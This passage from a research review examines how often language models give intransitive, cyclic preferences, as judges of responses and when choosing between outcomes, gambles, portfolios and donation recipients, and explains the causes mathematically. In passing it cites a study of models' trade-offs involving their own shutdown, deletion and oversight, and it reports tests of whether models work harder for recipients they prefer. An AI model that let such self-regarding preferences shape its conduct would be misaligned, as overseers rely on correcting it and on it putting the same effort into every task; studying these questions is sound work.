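Jahan and colleagues do not report how many triads they tested, so the margin of error for these rates is unknown. They also do not describe averaging the triads over both answer orders. In a separate test, they swapped the two answers and measured how often the judge agreed with human preferences. Gemini's accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points and Llama's by 1.7, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.5. Position bias may therefore account for some of the difference in cycle rates, although accuracy can change little even when many verdicts reverse, because the reversals can offset one another.

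In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested judges on questions from two chatbot benchmarks, with responses from strong and weak systems. They showed each pair of responses in both orders, let the judge declare a tie, and also recorded a tie when the two orders gave different verdicts. They examined sets of four or five responses and counted a set as a failure if any triad in it violated transitivity, including violations that involved ties. Among sets of four, the failure rate was 32.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, 14.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 11.7% for GPT-4o and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. Among sets of five, GPT-4o's rate rose to 24.3%, because a set of five contains ten triads instead of four.

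These rates look worse than those of Xu and colleagues mainly because they count sets of four rather than triads. Each set contains four triads, and a single bad one can make the set fail, so GPT-4o's 11.7% failure rate could mean that as few as 2.9% of triads are intransitive. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues did count triads. They asked three judges to compare responses for factuality, coherence or helpfulness alone, and 17% to 20% of triads violated transitivity. Asking about only one quality evidently does not guarantee consistent verdicts, perhaps because more responses tie.

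A third design is closer to document ranking, in which a model sorts texts by comparing them in pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small models (GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini, two Ministral models and two Gemma models). The models compared 200 school reading passages for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality, and human ratings provided a reference ranking. Neither task involves relevance to a search query, so the results may not apply to ranking search results.

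Brocai and Becker also counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts. They found no strict cycles for any judge on either collection. Most violations were triads with two ties and one win, which made up 3.6% to 29.3% of all triads, depending on the judge and the collection. In at most another 4.9% of triads, one text beat a second and the second beat a third, but the first and third tied.

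The rate of cycles expected by chance varies widely with the counting rule. Under Brocai and Becker's rule, a judge that flips a coin for every answer picks the same text in both orders, and so produces a winner, for half of all pairs. All three pairs have a winner in one triad out of eight, and a quarter of those triads are cycles, so strict cycles make up only 3.1% of all triads. The table gives the chance rate for each test.

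| Texts compared | Judges | What counts as a violation | Measured rate | Coin-flipping judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval responses, closest trio | GPT-4-Turbo; GPT-3.5-Turbo | Strict cycle after averaging both orders | 2.9%; 2.0% | 25% |
| Long answers | GPT-4o; Llama-4; Gemini-2.5 | Strict cycle, as a share of testable triads | 4.7%; 12.2%; 15.3% | 33% |
| School passages and essays | Six small models | Strict cycle with the same verdict in both orders | 0.0% | 3% |
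| School passages and essays | The same six models | Any violation, with changed verdicts as ties | 4% to 29% | 59% |
| Sets of four chatbot responses | Five models | Any violation in the set, with changed verdicts as ties | 7% to 32% | 94% |

Every judge did better than chance, but chance is easy to beat. A judge that always chose the first text would do even better on the school texts, because every pair would count as a tie and no triad would violate transitivity.

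### Newer judges and reasoning

Larger judges usually violate transitivity less often. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the rate fell with each increase in size from Llama's 3B model to its 70B model, and Brocai and Becker found that it fell with size within each model family. But GPT-4o did worse than Llama-3.1-70B, and the 9B version of Gemma 2 was more consistent than the 27B version.

A model's release date is a poor guide to how often its judgments form cycles. Llama-4-Scout and Gemini-2.5-flash both came out after GPT-4o and had two to three times its cycle rate. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini had a violation rate of 10% to 14%, compared with 4% to 5% for Ministral-3-14B.

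The little evidence on reasoning suggests that it makes cycles more common. Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same size trained to reproduce the reasoning of a larger one. The reasoning model's judgments were intransitive in 44.6% of sets of four texts, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary model. They suggest that training on mathematics weakened the reasoning model's ability to judge. But they compared only one pair of small models, which differ in more than whether they reason.

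For their closest trio, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts with and without a prompt to write out its reasoning before choosing. Writing out its reasoning made the model less sensitive to order. All three verdicts stayed the same when the responses swapped places on 301 instructions, up from 217. But the number of instructions with a violation rose from 23 to 47 without the tie band, and from 68 to 153 with it.

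Part of that increase may come from the scoring. A model that has already argued for one response probably chooses it with near certainty. If it then chooses the other response when the order is swapped, the two probabilities average almost exactly 50%, so the verdict is either a tie or decided by a trivial difference. This would explain how reasoning could reduce position bias and still add violations.

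The newest judges in these tests are the small GPT-5.4 models, so the tests don't show how often the judgments of the largest 2026 models form cycles.

### Near-ties and position effects

A sceptic could argue that judges do not have cyclic preferences about quality. When a judge can barely tell two texts apart, it may choose based on their position or something else unrelated to quality, and these arbitrary choices may produce the cycles.

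Much of the evidence supports the sceptic. When Brocai and Becker swapped the order of the passages, GPT-5.4-mini made the same choice in 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but in only 66% of the closest pairs. Across their tests, judges that changed their verdicts more often also violated transitivity more often (correlation 0.93).

Xu and colleagues grouped the instructions by whether the order of the answers changed any verdict. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the closest trio, order changed none of the three verdicts on 217 instructions, and only one of these had a transitivity violation. The other 588 instructions had 67 violations. GPT-3.5-Turbo left hardly any order-independent cases to examine, because order changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions.

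The treatment of ties matters as much. Wang and colleagues added up the judge's probabilities across both orders and took the most likely outcome, instead of recording a tie whenever the two orders gave different results. This cut GPT-4o's failure rate on sets of four from 11.7% to 2.8%. The judge was the same, so most of the original violations came from the rule for combining its answers.

But requiring agreement in both orders removes weak preferences along with position effects. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time in either order. The researcher records a cycle only if all six answers point the same way around the loop, which happens just 12% of the time. The zeros that Brocai and Becker report are therefore good evidence against strong cycles but much weaker evidence against mild ones.

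The samples also appear to be small. Brocai and Becker's percentages are all consistent with about 243 triads of passages and 225 triads of essays for each judge. If those were the sample sizes, a judge whose true rate of cycles was slightly over 1% could still produce none.

Position bias cannot explain every cycle either. Averaging over both orders removes the cycles that a constant position bias creates when each response has a fixed score, yet 23 cycles remained in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on the closest trio. Some may have arisen because repeated calls differ slightly even at a temperature of 0. The others imply that the judge's assessment of a response depended on which response it was compared with.

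Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own criteria can produce cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. With the standard prompt, their only evidence for this is the single violation among 217 order-stable instructions, which is very little. The evidence is somewhat better with another prompt. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned aloud and followed a checklist of questions about the response, five of 268 order-stable instructions (about 2%) had violations, with or without the tie band. This result still comes from one judge and one trio of systems.

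The sceptic is thus right about most of the recorded violations, but has not been shown to be right about all of them. Comparing models with people would help, since people also find close calls hard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also applied its consistency tests to human evaluators and reports substantial instability in their judgments.

Even a real cycle may do little harm to a ranking. Brocai and Becker argue that a wrong verdict on two texts of nearly equal quality barely changes their positions, while a wrong verdict on two texts far apart in quality distorts the ranking substantially. On the school passages, Gemma-3-4B violated transitivity in 27% of triads and GPT-5.4-nano in 11%, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. The three judges that Jahan and colleagues tested agreed with human preferences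 68% to 69% of the time, although their cycle rates differed threefold.

The argument is weaker for a leaderboard whose top systems perform almost equally well. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more there, and GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles in those comparisons.

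## Cycles when models choose between outcomes, gambles and tasks

A model that prefers a kayak to a horse can't be wrong in the way a judge model can be wrong about which of two essays is better, so researchers who study such preferences mainly check whether they are consistent. Their results range from cycles in under 1% of triads to failures in about 40% of tests, and both figures come from work using the same list of options.

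### Preferences between states of the world

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between the outcomes on their list, which ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then estimated the probability that a randomly drawn triad of outcomes formed a cycle. This probability fell steeply as the models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and was below 1% for the largest models. Larger models also gave more decisive answers.

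They also fitted utility scores to each model's choices, using a random utility model in which each outcome's value follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chance that outcome x beats outcome y is

Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84% of the time. The outcome with the higher mean is always the favourite, so the fitted scores cannot form a cycle. These scores predicted choices held back from the fitting, and they did so more accurately for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

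On such a varied list, though, a cycle rate below 1% is not hard to reach. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of the 500 outcomes but flips a coin whenever two are within 25 places of each other. It decides about one pair in ten by chance, yet only 0.36% of random triads are cyclic. A cycle can form only if the middle option is close to both of the others, which is rare when triads are drawn at random.

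The choice of pairs also makes the cycle rate harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues focused on close pairs, which should raise the rate. But their procedure also has an optional final step that fills in unasked pairs with the fitted scores' predictions when those are confident enough. These predictions all follow one ranking, so including them would lower the rate. The paper does not state whether the sampled triads included any of these filled-in pairs.

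### Improving one option step by step

The MINT Lab's preprint *Incoherent Values?* tests for a kind of cycle that random triads rarely include. It starts from an option A and a slightly better version, A-plus. A model that prefers A to another option, B, should also prefer A-plus to B, because A-plus has more of whatever made A attractive. If the model prefers B to A-plus, its preferences form a cycle: A-plus over A, A over B, and B over A-plus.

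The lab took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, changing a single property. For example, the seven versions of ten minutes of human happiness ranged from barely noticeable contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The lab then had the models compare every version with a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator from death, and checked whether they ever chose an outcome less often as it improved.

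Averaged over all the models, the win rate rose or stayed level all the way up only 59.5% of the time. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open model, became less likely to choose the human's happiness over the alligator at two of the six upward steps.

Random triads would mostly miss this. If all 700 steps were put in a single list, only 2.6% of random triads would contain two steps from the same ladder. When a random triad does contain two options of similar value, the model's preference between them is usually weak, so a cycle may be due to chance. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are also close in value, but they differ in only one respect, so their order is obvious when the model compares them directly. When the model compares each of them with an alligator instead, that difference is small beside the many differences between a happy person and an alligator.

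A fall in the win rate does not always create a cycle, so the result does not mean that 40% of ladders contain one. Suppose step 4 beats step 3 nearly every time, step 3 beats the alligator in 90% of trials, and step 4 beats the alligator in 80%. The win rate against the alligator has fallen, but the majority choices are still transitive, with step 4 first, step 3 second and the alligator last. A fall always violates strong stochastic transitivity, but it violates the weak form only if it crosses 50%. The lab's summary does not give the number of falls that crossed 50%.

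Noise is a bigger problem. The lab's alligator example used 20 trials per step. At that sample size, a perfectly coherent model whose true win rate rose evenly from 20% to 80% would show at least one fall in about 81% of ladders, while a model that switched abruptly from never choosing the ladder option to always choosing it would show none. A model can therefore score better by being more decisive as well as by being more coherent, and without a simulated baseline it is hard to tell how much of the 40% is due to noise.

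The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.1% and 76.0%, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and 41.3%, and the base version of GLM-4.5, which has not been trained as an assistant, scored 10.1%. The lab found that turning on reasoning generally raised a model's score. It suggests that reasoning and later training both make values more coherent, but they may only make answers more decisive. The lab also concludes that size alone does not determine coherence. This is better supported within one family of models, since GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

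### Gambles and portfolios

Song and colleagues gave their ten Llama models five sets of gambles, three that Tversky had designed to produce cycles and two newer ones. Of the 600 Bayes factors they calculated for their two definitions of transitivity, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, rather than from base models.

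This test is easier than Tversky's because the Llama models read the chance of winning as a number instead of judging it from an area on a disc. One of the five sets also differs from the original. As printed in the paper, it includes a 10-in-24 chance of $4.75 and a 10-in-24 chance of $4.24, so the first gamble is clearly better than the second.

The base models showed no violations, but this is not strong evidence that their preferences are transitive. The test of weak stochastic transitivity is inconclusive for a model that always picks the first gamble, so perhaps only the chat versions had preferences firm enough to violate transitivity.

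Buchanan and Foster found similarly high consistency when twelve models chose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return of 2% to 18% and a standard deviation (how widely returns vary) of 10% to 55%. After correcting for position, they took triads in which a model chose A over B and B over C, and checked whether it also chose A over C. Random answers would pass this test half the time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-70B always passed, and seven other models passed at least 95.7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 85.7% of the time, although the paper's text gives 95.7% as the lowest score.

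The share of cycles among all triads is probably lower than these failure rates. A cyclic triad always begins with a chain, but a transitive triad does so a third of the time if the labels A, B and C are unrelated to value. Under that assumption, a failure rate of v corresponds to a cycle rate of v / (3 − 2v) among all triads. This gives about 1.5% for a model that agrees 95.7% of the time and 5.3% for Haiku. If the portfolio labelled B was usually intermediate by design, the true rates are closer to the original failure rates of 4.3% and 14.3%.

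Portfolios may produce few cycles because two numbers describe each one completely. Buchanan and Foster fitted every model's choices with the formula

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. For the seven models with public parameters, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one portfolio over the other. Take a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with 5% and 10%. With a β of 0.004, roughly that of GPT-4o mini, the riskier portfolio is worth 6 and the safer one 4.5. With a β of 0.011, roughly that of Ministral-3-8B, the values are −1 and 3.6. The two models choose differently, but each is following a single scale, which rules out cycles.

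The models did much worse at ignoring irrelevant details. When both labels referred to the same portfolio, GPT-4o gave about 99.5% of the probability to one label, and Llama-3.1-8B gave about 58%. Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias does no economic harm because the model gets the same portfolio either way. That is true of identical portfolios, but a strong bias could also determine the choice between nearly equal ones. Buchanan and Foster corrected for the bias in their other tests.

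They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk. It should make no difference to the odds between the original two. They scored each model by

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the log odds, so that 1 means no change. Scores ran from 0.920 for Llama-3.1-8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.920 corresponds to odds changing by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.122 to a factor of about 15.

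A 15-fold change in the odds need not alter the choice. If the odds fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 65 to 1, the model still picks the same portfolio almost every time. Gemma 4 was also the most decisive model. Its token scores responded to differences in value almost 40 times as strongly as Llama-3.1-8B's, so its odds had further to move. Buchanan and Foster accept that the order of preference is fairly stable and that the instability shows only near indifference. Still, a count of cyclic triads cannot detect this failure, because each comparison in a triad offers just two options. It also cannot detect a conflict between a model's choices and the prices it puts on gambles, which *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* examines.

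### Tasks and donations

Preferences between tasks are similarly stable in order but not in strength. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, including writing a short poem, planning the sabotage of nuclear plants and doing nothing. They answered either in free text or in a fixed format that ruled out refusal. With doing nothing set at zero, the tasks' Bradley–Terry scores had the same signs in both formats, so the same tasks scored above doing nothing, but the scores often differed substantially in size.

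The two models also chose between sequences of two tasks. A sequence's score tended to rise with the sum of its tasks' scores, but not reliably. For Haiku, doing nothing scored below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. This is not a cycle, because a second task can be unwelcome after the first, but it makes single-task scores a poor guide to preferences between longer assignments. Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent cycles, so they do not show how often the underlying choices were cyclic.

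*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares two ways of measuring five unnamed frontier models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. The researchers asked each model to choose between the recipients in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two rankings agreed closely for every model, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

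A model's rankings can agree closely even if its preferences contain many cycles. Suppose a model sorts the 36 recipients into four bands of nine and always prefers a recipient in a higher band, but its preferences within each band are as cyclic as possible. Each band then contains 30 cyclic triads, for a total of 120, or 1.7% of all triads. Each recipient wins four of its eight comparisons within its band, so ratings based on wins leave the band's members tied. A direct ranking that kept the bands in order would still have a correlation of 0.97 with those ratings, higher than any that Slama and colleagues found. Their result is therefore good evidence of a stable broad ranking but provides little evidence about cycles among close options.

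### Why the results differ

The five studies measured different things, so their figures don't contradict each other as sharply as they seem to.

| Study | Options | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 varied outcomes | Probability of a cycle in random triads | Below 1% for the largest models |
| *Incoherent Values?* | 100 ladders of seven steps | Win rate against a fixed alternative never falls | Passed 59.5% of the time |
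| Song and colleagues | Five sets of five gambles | Bayes factors for two kinds of transitivity | 11 violations in 600 |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios described by two numbers | Third choice agrees with a chain of two | Passed 86% to 100% of the time |
| Slama and colleagues | 36 donation recipients | Correlation between two rankings | 0.91 to 0.92 |

Differences between the models explain little of this. Llama-3.1-8B passed 99.4% of the scored portfolio triads and 60.0% of the ladder tests. The ladder tests also used newer models than Mazeika and colleagues did, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If coherence simply grew with capability, those models should have done better.

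The options matter more. A model can compare any two portfolios with one formula because they always differ in the same two numbers, but no such formula exists for comparing human happiness with the life of an alligator. Trade-offs that concern the model itself may be harder still. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models about trade-offs involving their own shutdown, deletion, oversight and leisure time. According to Slama and colleagues, the study found that most models lacked a unified preference structure.

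The results also depend on the threshold for failure. A drop from 90% to 85% can fail a whole ladder, even though the majority choice stays the same. Random variation can cause that drop when researchers sample answers, but not when they read exact probabilities, as Buchanan and Foster did for models with public parameters. Sampling and thresholds may also explain why base models never failed the Llama tests while the GLM base model failed about nine in ten ladder tests. The Bayesian method can leave weak or position-driven answers undecided, whereas every dip counts as a failure in the ladder test.

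Large models most likely have a fairly stable broad ranking of very different outcomes but trade off similar ones unreliably. Counting only the ladder falls that cross 50%, with enough trials to rule out noise, would test this directly.

### What a low cycle rate shows about values

Mazeika and colleagues use low cycle rates as part of their argument that large models have values. The argument depends on such a result because no utility score fits cyclic preferences. But a transitive ranking is not enough to show that a model has values. As a control, Slama and colleagues asked their models to rank the recipients alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. Choices based on that ranking would never form a cycle, but they would not show that the models care more about recipients whose names come earlier in the alphabet.

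Mazeika and colleagues found further evidence that the ranking is not just a product of the forced choice between "A" and "B". When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the models would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility score more than 60% of the time. Simple linear formulas could also predict the utility scores from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In answering the painting question, however, the models only said what they would do.

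People usually work harder for things they value. Slama and colleagues tested whether models do the same and found a clear effect only in advice. When they asked which of two recipients a user should give money to, the models' recommendations closely matched their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they liked less. In the August 2026 version of the study, Slama and colleagues report that models gave advice in line with their own preferences whether simulated users' priorities agreed or conflicted with those preferences. This matters to anyone who asks models for advice, but the agreement is not surprising, because recommending a recipient is so similar to stating a preference.

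The effect nearly disappeared on other tasks. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models scored higher for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no significant relationship. None of the five models performed significantly better for recipients it preferred on GAIA, which requires several steps and tool use, or on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges.

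The last two results are weak evidence that there is no effect. Each model made 1,325 attempts at GAIA tasks and 400 at Cybench tasks for its five favourite recipients, and the same numbers for its five least favourite. If attempts were independent and half succeeded, the difference in success rate between the two groups would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points on GAIA and 3.5 on Cybench, so an effect as small as the one on BoolQ would be undetectable.

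*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a test better suited to detecting effort. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If the text won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, taken from the top or bottom third of that model's preferences. A panel of three judge models found no reliable improvement on any task when a preferred outcome was at stake. The models wrote no better to save 1,000 human lives than they did in a contest with no stated outcome. They did write better when told to try harder.

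The models' writing got worse overall when the same prompts offered a harmful outcome, such as funding for bioweapons, which weakens the objection that they ignored the stakes because they recognized the competition as fictional. A stronger objection is that writing quality is only one sign of effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation did depend on the recipient. Stated preferences may affect whether a model keeps working without affecting how well it writes.

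Preferences can also change when a decision involves another player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment when answering the questions than when playing. This mismatch could exist even if cycles were rare in both settings, because each set of choices could follow its own consistent ranking.

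A high cycle rate would not show that a model has no values. Some students in Tversky's experiment presumably wanted the money even though their choices between gambles formed cycles.

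## Why the answers cycle

Some cycles in a language model's answers arise by chance, and these disappear when the researcher repeats the questions enough times. If a cycle persists, the options' scores must depend on which options are being compared or on how the question is worded.

### What fixed scores rule out

The rule that turns a model's token scores into probabilities is called softmax. Buchanan and Foster prove that choosing a label by this rule is equivalent to a random utility model in which the chooser adds a random shock to every label's score and takes the label with the highest total:

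total for label i = u_i + T × ε_i.

Here u_i is the label's score, T is the temperature, and ε_i is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a draw below x is e^(−e^(−x)).

The two procedures agree because the difference between two Gumbel draws falls below z with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Label 1 wins when ε_2 − ε_1 is less than (u_1 − u_2)/T, so

probability of label 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_1 − u_2)/T)),

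which is the softmax formula for two tokens.

Suppose options A, B and C have scores s_A, s_B and s_C that stay fixed across comparisons. A beats B more than half the time exactly when s_A exceeds s_B. If s_A exceeds s_B and s_B exceeds s_C, then s_A exceeds s_C, so A also beats C more than half the time. Temperature changes how often the favourite wins but not which option is the favourite, so the majority choices stay transitive however much of this noise there is.

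Fixed scores also make the leads cancel around any loop:

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0.

In a lasting cycle, A leads B, B leads C and C leads A. If each option had the same score in every comparison, the three leads would add up to zero. They can't, because all three are positive, so at least one option must have different scores in different comparisons. For example, each option could score 2 against the option it beats and 1 against the option it loses to.

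A language model computes its scores afresh from each prompt, so they can change from one prompt to the next, and only the ranking of labels within a single prompt must be transitive. Buchanan and Foster observed such changes in their portfolio experiments, where adding an irrelevant third portfolio changed every model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

### Sampling noise

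Even with fixed scores, single answers can cycle by chance, as the chooser with odds of 4 to 1 did in 7.5% of triads. Changing the temperature can separate these chance cycles from lasting ones. Suppose a model's scores for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, single answers to the three comparisons cycle 24% of the time. At 0.1, the gaps between scores count ten times as much, and the answers cycle only 3% of the time.

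Suppose instead that A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 0.2. At a temperature of 1, single answers cycle 26% of the time, which is almost impossible to distinguish from the first case. At a temperature of 0.1, they cycle 69% of the time. This test works only for direct answers, since a lower temperature also changes what a model writes when it reasons first.

Noise can't explain every cycle. Buchanan and Foster read the token scores of seven models directly, which removes sampling error, and six of the seven still failed some triads after the correction for position. But each model was tested on only 180 triads (1,080 prompts, with each pair in both orders), so the lowest failure rate, 0.6%, is a single triad.

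### Position effects

A constant bias toward the first option creates cycles if the researcher shows each pair in only one order, and averaging over both orders removes those cycles. Buchanan and Foster average the scores instead of the win rates. If A's true lead over B is d and the first position adds b, A leads by d + b when it comes first and by d − b when it comes second. The average is d, so this method recovers the size of the lead as well as its direction.

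The first position might help some options more than others. Suppose it adds b_A to A and b_B to B. A's average lead is then

½ [ (d + b_A) + (d − b_B) ] = d + (b_A − b_B)/2.

A would have the same lead if each option's score rose by half its own bonus. The bias can distort the ranking, but no cycle can form because each option still has one score. A position effect can produce a cycle after averaging only if the bonus also depends on the opponent. Suppose three options have equal scores and the first position adds one point to A against B, to B against C, and to C against A, but nothing in the reverse matchups. On average, A then leads B, B leads C, and C leads A by half a point each, which corresponds to a 62% win rate in each pairing.

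There is little sign that position causes the remaining cycles in the portfolio tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had some of the strongest position biases, but none failed a triad after the correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly weaker bias and failed most often. However, a strong bias may also have kept close triads out of the test. If position decides every sampled answer about a pair, the corrected lead is zero, and any triad that needs that pair for its opening chain is excluded.

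Buchanan and Foster also suggest that sensitivity to position makes a model's odds easier to disturb with an irrelevant third portfolio, but their data give this little support. Scores for the two problems have a correlation of only 0.24 across the twelve models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an extreme position bias but one of the steadiest sets of odds.

### Criteria whose weights change

Judging by several criteria doesn't in itself cause cycles. If a judge model rates accuracy, clarity and completeness and adds the ratings with fixed weights, each response has one total, and the totals form a ranking. The trouble starts when the weights vary from pair to pair. Consider three responses with these ratings:

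| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 8 |

A, B and C each score 17 in total, so a judge that weights the qualities equally would call them tied. A judge that decides each pair by the quality on which the two differ most picks A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for completeness. Taking more samples or swapping the order would not remove this cycle.

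A judge that picks whichever response wins on more qualities would cycle in the opposite direction. B beats A on clarity and completeness, C beats B on accuracy and completeness, and A beats C on accuracy and clarity. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the results of a benchmark that records accuracy, response time and answer length. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. A search for such cycles found at least one in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. This shows that conflicting criteria are common, but the search did not measure how often three models picked at random would form a cycle.

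The evidence that language models change their weights in this way is indirect. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked judge models whether a response broke a rule, showing the rule either alone or within a larger set. In one case, a response told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules at once. Such inconsistencies became more common in every model tested as the set of rules grew, and they nearly always made the judge more lenient.

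A criterion can therefore count for less when the prompt contains other criteria. But Liao and colleagues judged one response at a time and did not look for cycles. The criteria's weights could cause a cycle only if they changed with the responses being compared, and the experiment kept the response the same.

Some simple rules never lead to cycles. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the ranking didn't settle the answer, the models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even against a bundle of 20 lesser ones. They rarely mentioned that they were assuming the person would choose this way. The assumption may well be wrong, but it can't produce a cycle, because the order of priority never changes.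 The phone shopper's rule is similar except that she ignores small differences in battery life, and that exception lets her choices cycle.

Shifting weights may not be the whole explanation, either. When Wang and colleagues told judges to compare responses on a single quality, the judges still violated transitivity. But a quality such as helpfulness may combine several criteria, so shifting weights could still explain that result.

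### Several orderings averaged together

Suppose a model writes out its reasoning before recommending a holiday destination. In a third of its runs it reasons about cost and ranks the destinations A, B, C from best to worst. In another third it reasons about food and ranks them B, C, A. In the remaining third it reasons about weather and ranks them C, A, B. Every run follows a transitive ranking, yet over many runs A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

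This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. In his version, three voters each hold one of the rankings, and their majority decisions form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues trace the observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century, and credit the economist Kenneth May with extending it in 1954 to choices that vary at random. The professor whose nearest meeting place depends on the day is an example with one person.

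The paradox is compatible with the softmax result. Once a model has written its reasoning, that text becomes part of the context and affects the scores of the labels. Averaging over runs therefore combines answers from different contexts, in which the options' scores can differ. Averaging over several wordings of a question can have the same effect.

The triangle inequality limits the cycles that averaging over rankings can produce. If a model draws a ranking at random and follows it, the win rates around a loop of three options add up to at most 2, so they can't all exceed two thirds. If each option beats the next 90% of the time, the model must be doing something else. The judge that decides by the largest difference, for instance, would have win rates of 100% around the loop.

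### Testing for several orderings

Chawla and colleagues argue that averaging explains much of the intransitivity in language models' answers. Models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, then from many annotators' feedback, so they might absorb several rankings at once. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, on their four lists of 50 items.

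Their test of the strong-transitivity deficit rejected a single noisy ordering as an explanation for every reported combination of model and list, even with wording and order held fixed. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

A deficit can occur without any cycle, so the rejection is weaker evidence of cycles than it may seem. The excess over the simulated deficits ranged from 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the runaway-car dilemmas to 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations.

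They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. In this mixture, the chance that option i beats option j is

Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_ik − θ_jk))) ].

For each answer, the model draws component k with probability π_k. With probability α_k it flips a coin, and otherwise it follows that component's scores θ. Chawla and colleagues present this as a description of behaviour and make no claim about how the models compute their answers.

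Even two components can produce a cycle if one is more decisive than the other. Suppose one component has a weight of 60% and scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, while the other has a weight of 40% and scores them at 8, 4 and 0. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and C beats A 53% of the time. The second component determines the favorite between A and B and between B and C because it is much more decisive on those pairs. Between A and C, both components are fairly decisive, so the one with the larger weight prevails.

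To summarise a fit, they computed an effective number of components,

exp( −Σ_k π_k ln π_k ),

which is 1 if a single component has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 if they split it 90 to 10. The table gives this number for each model and list, followed in brackets by the median excess deficit in percentage points. An asterisk marks a fit that failed their checks for reliability.

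| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 (7.8) | 4.1 (2.1) | 1.6* (2.4) | 3.0 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 (2.6) | 2.0 (1.9) | 2.0 (1.2) | 2.2 (1.7) |
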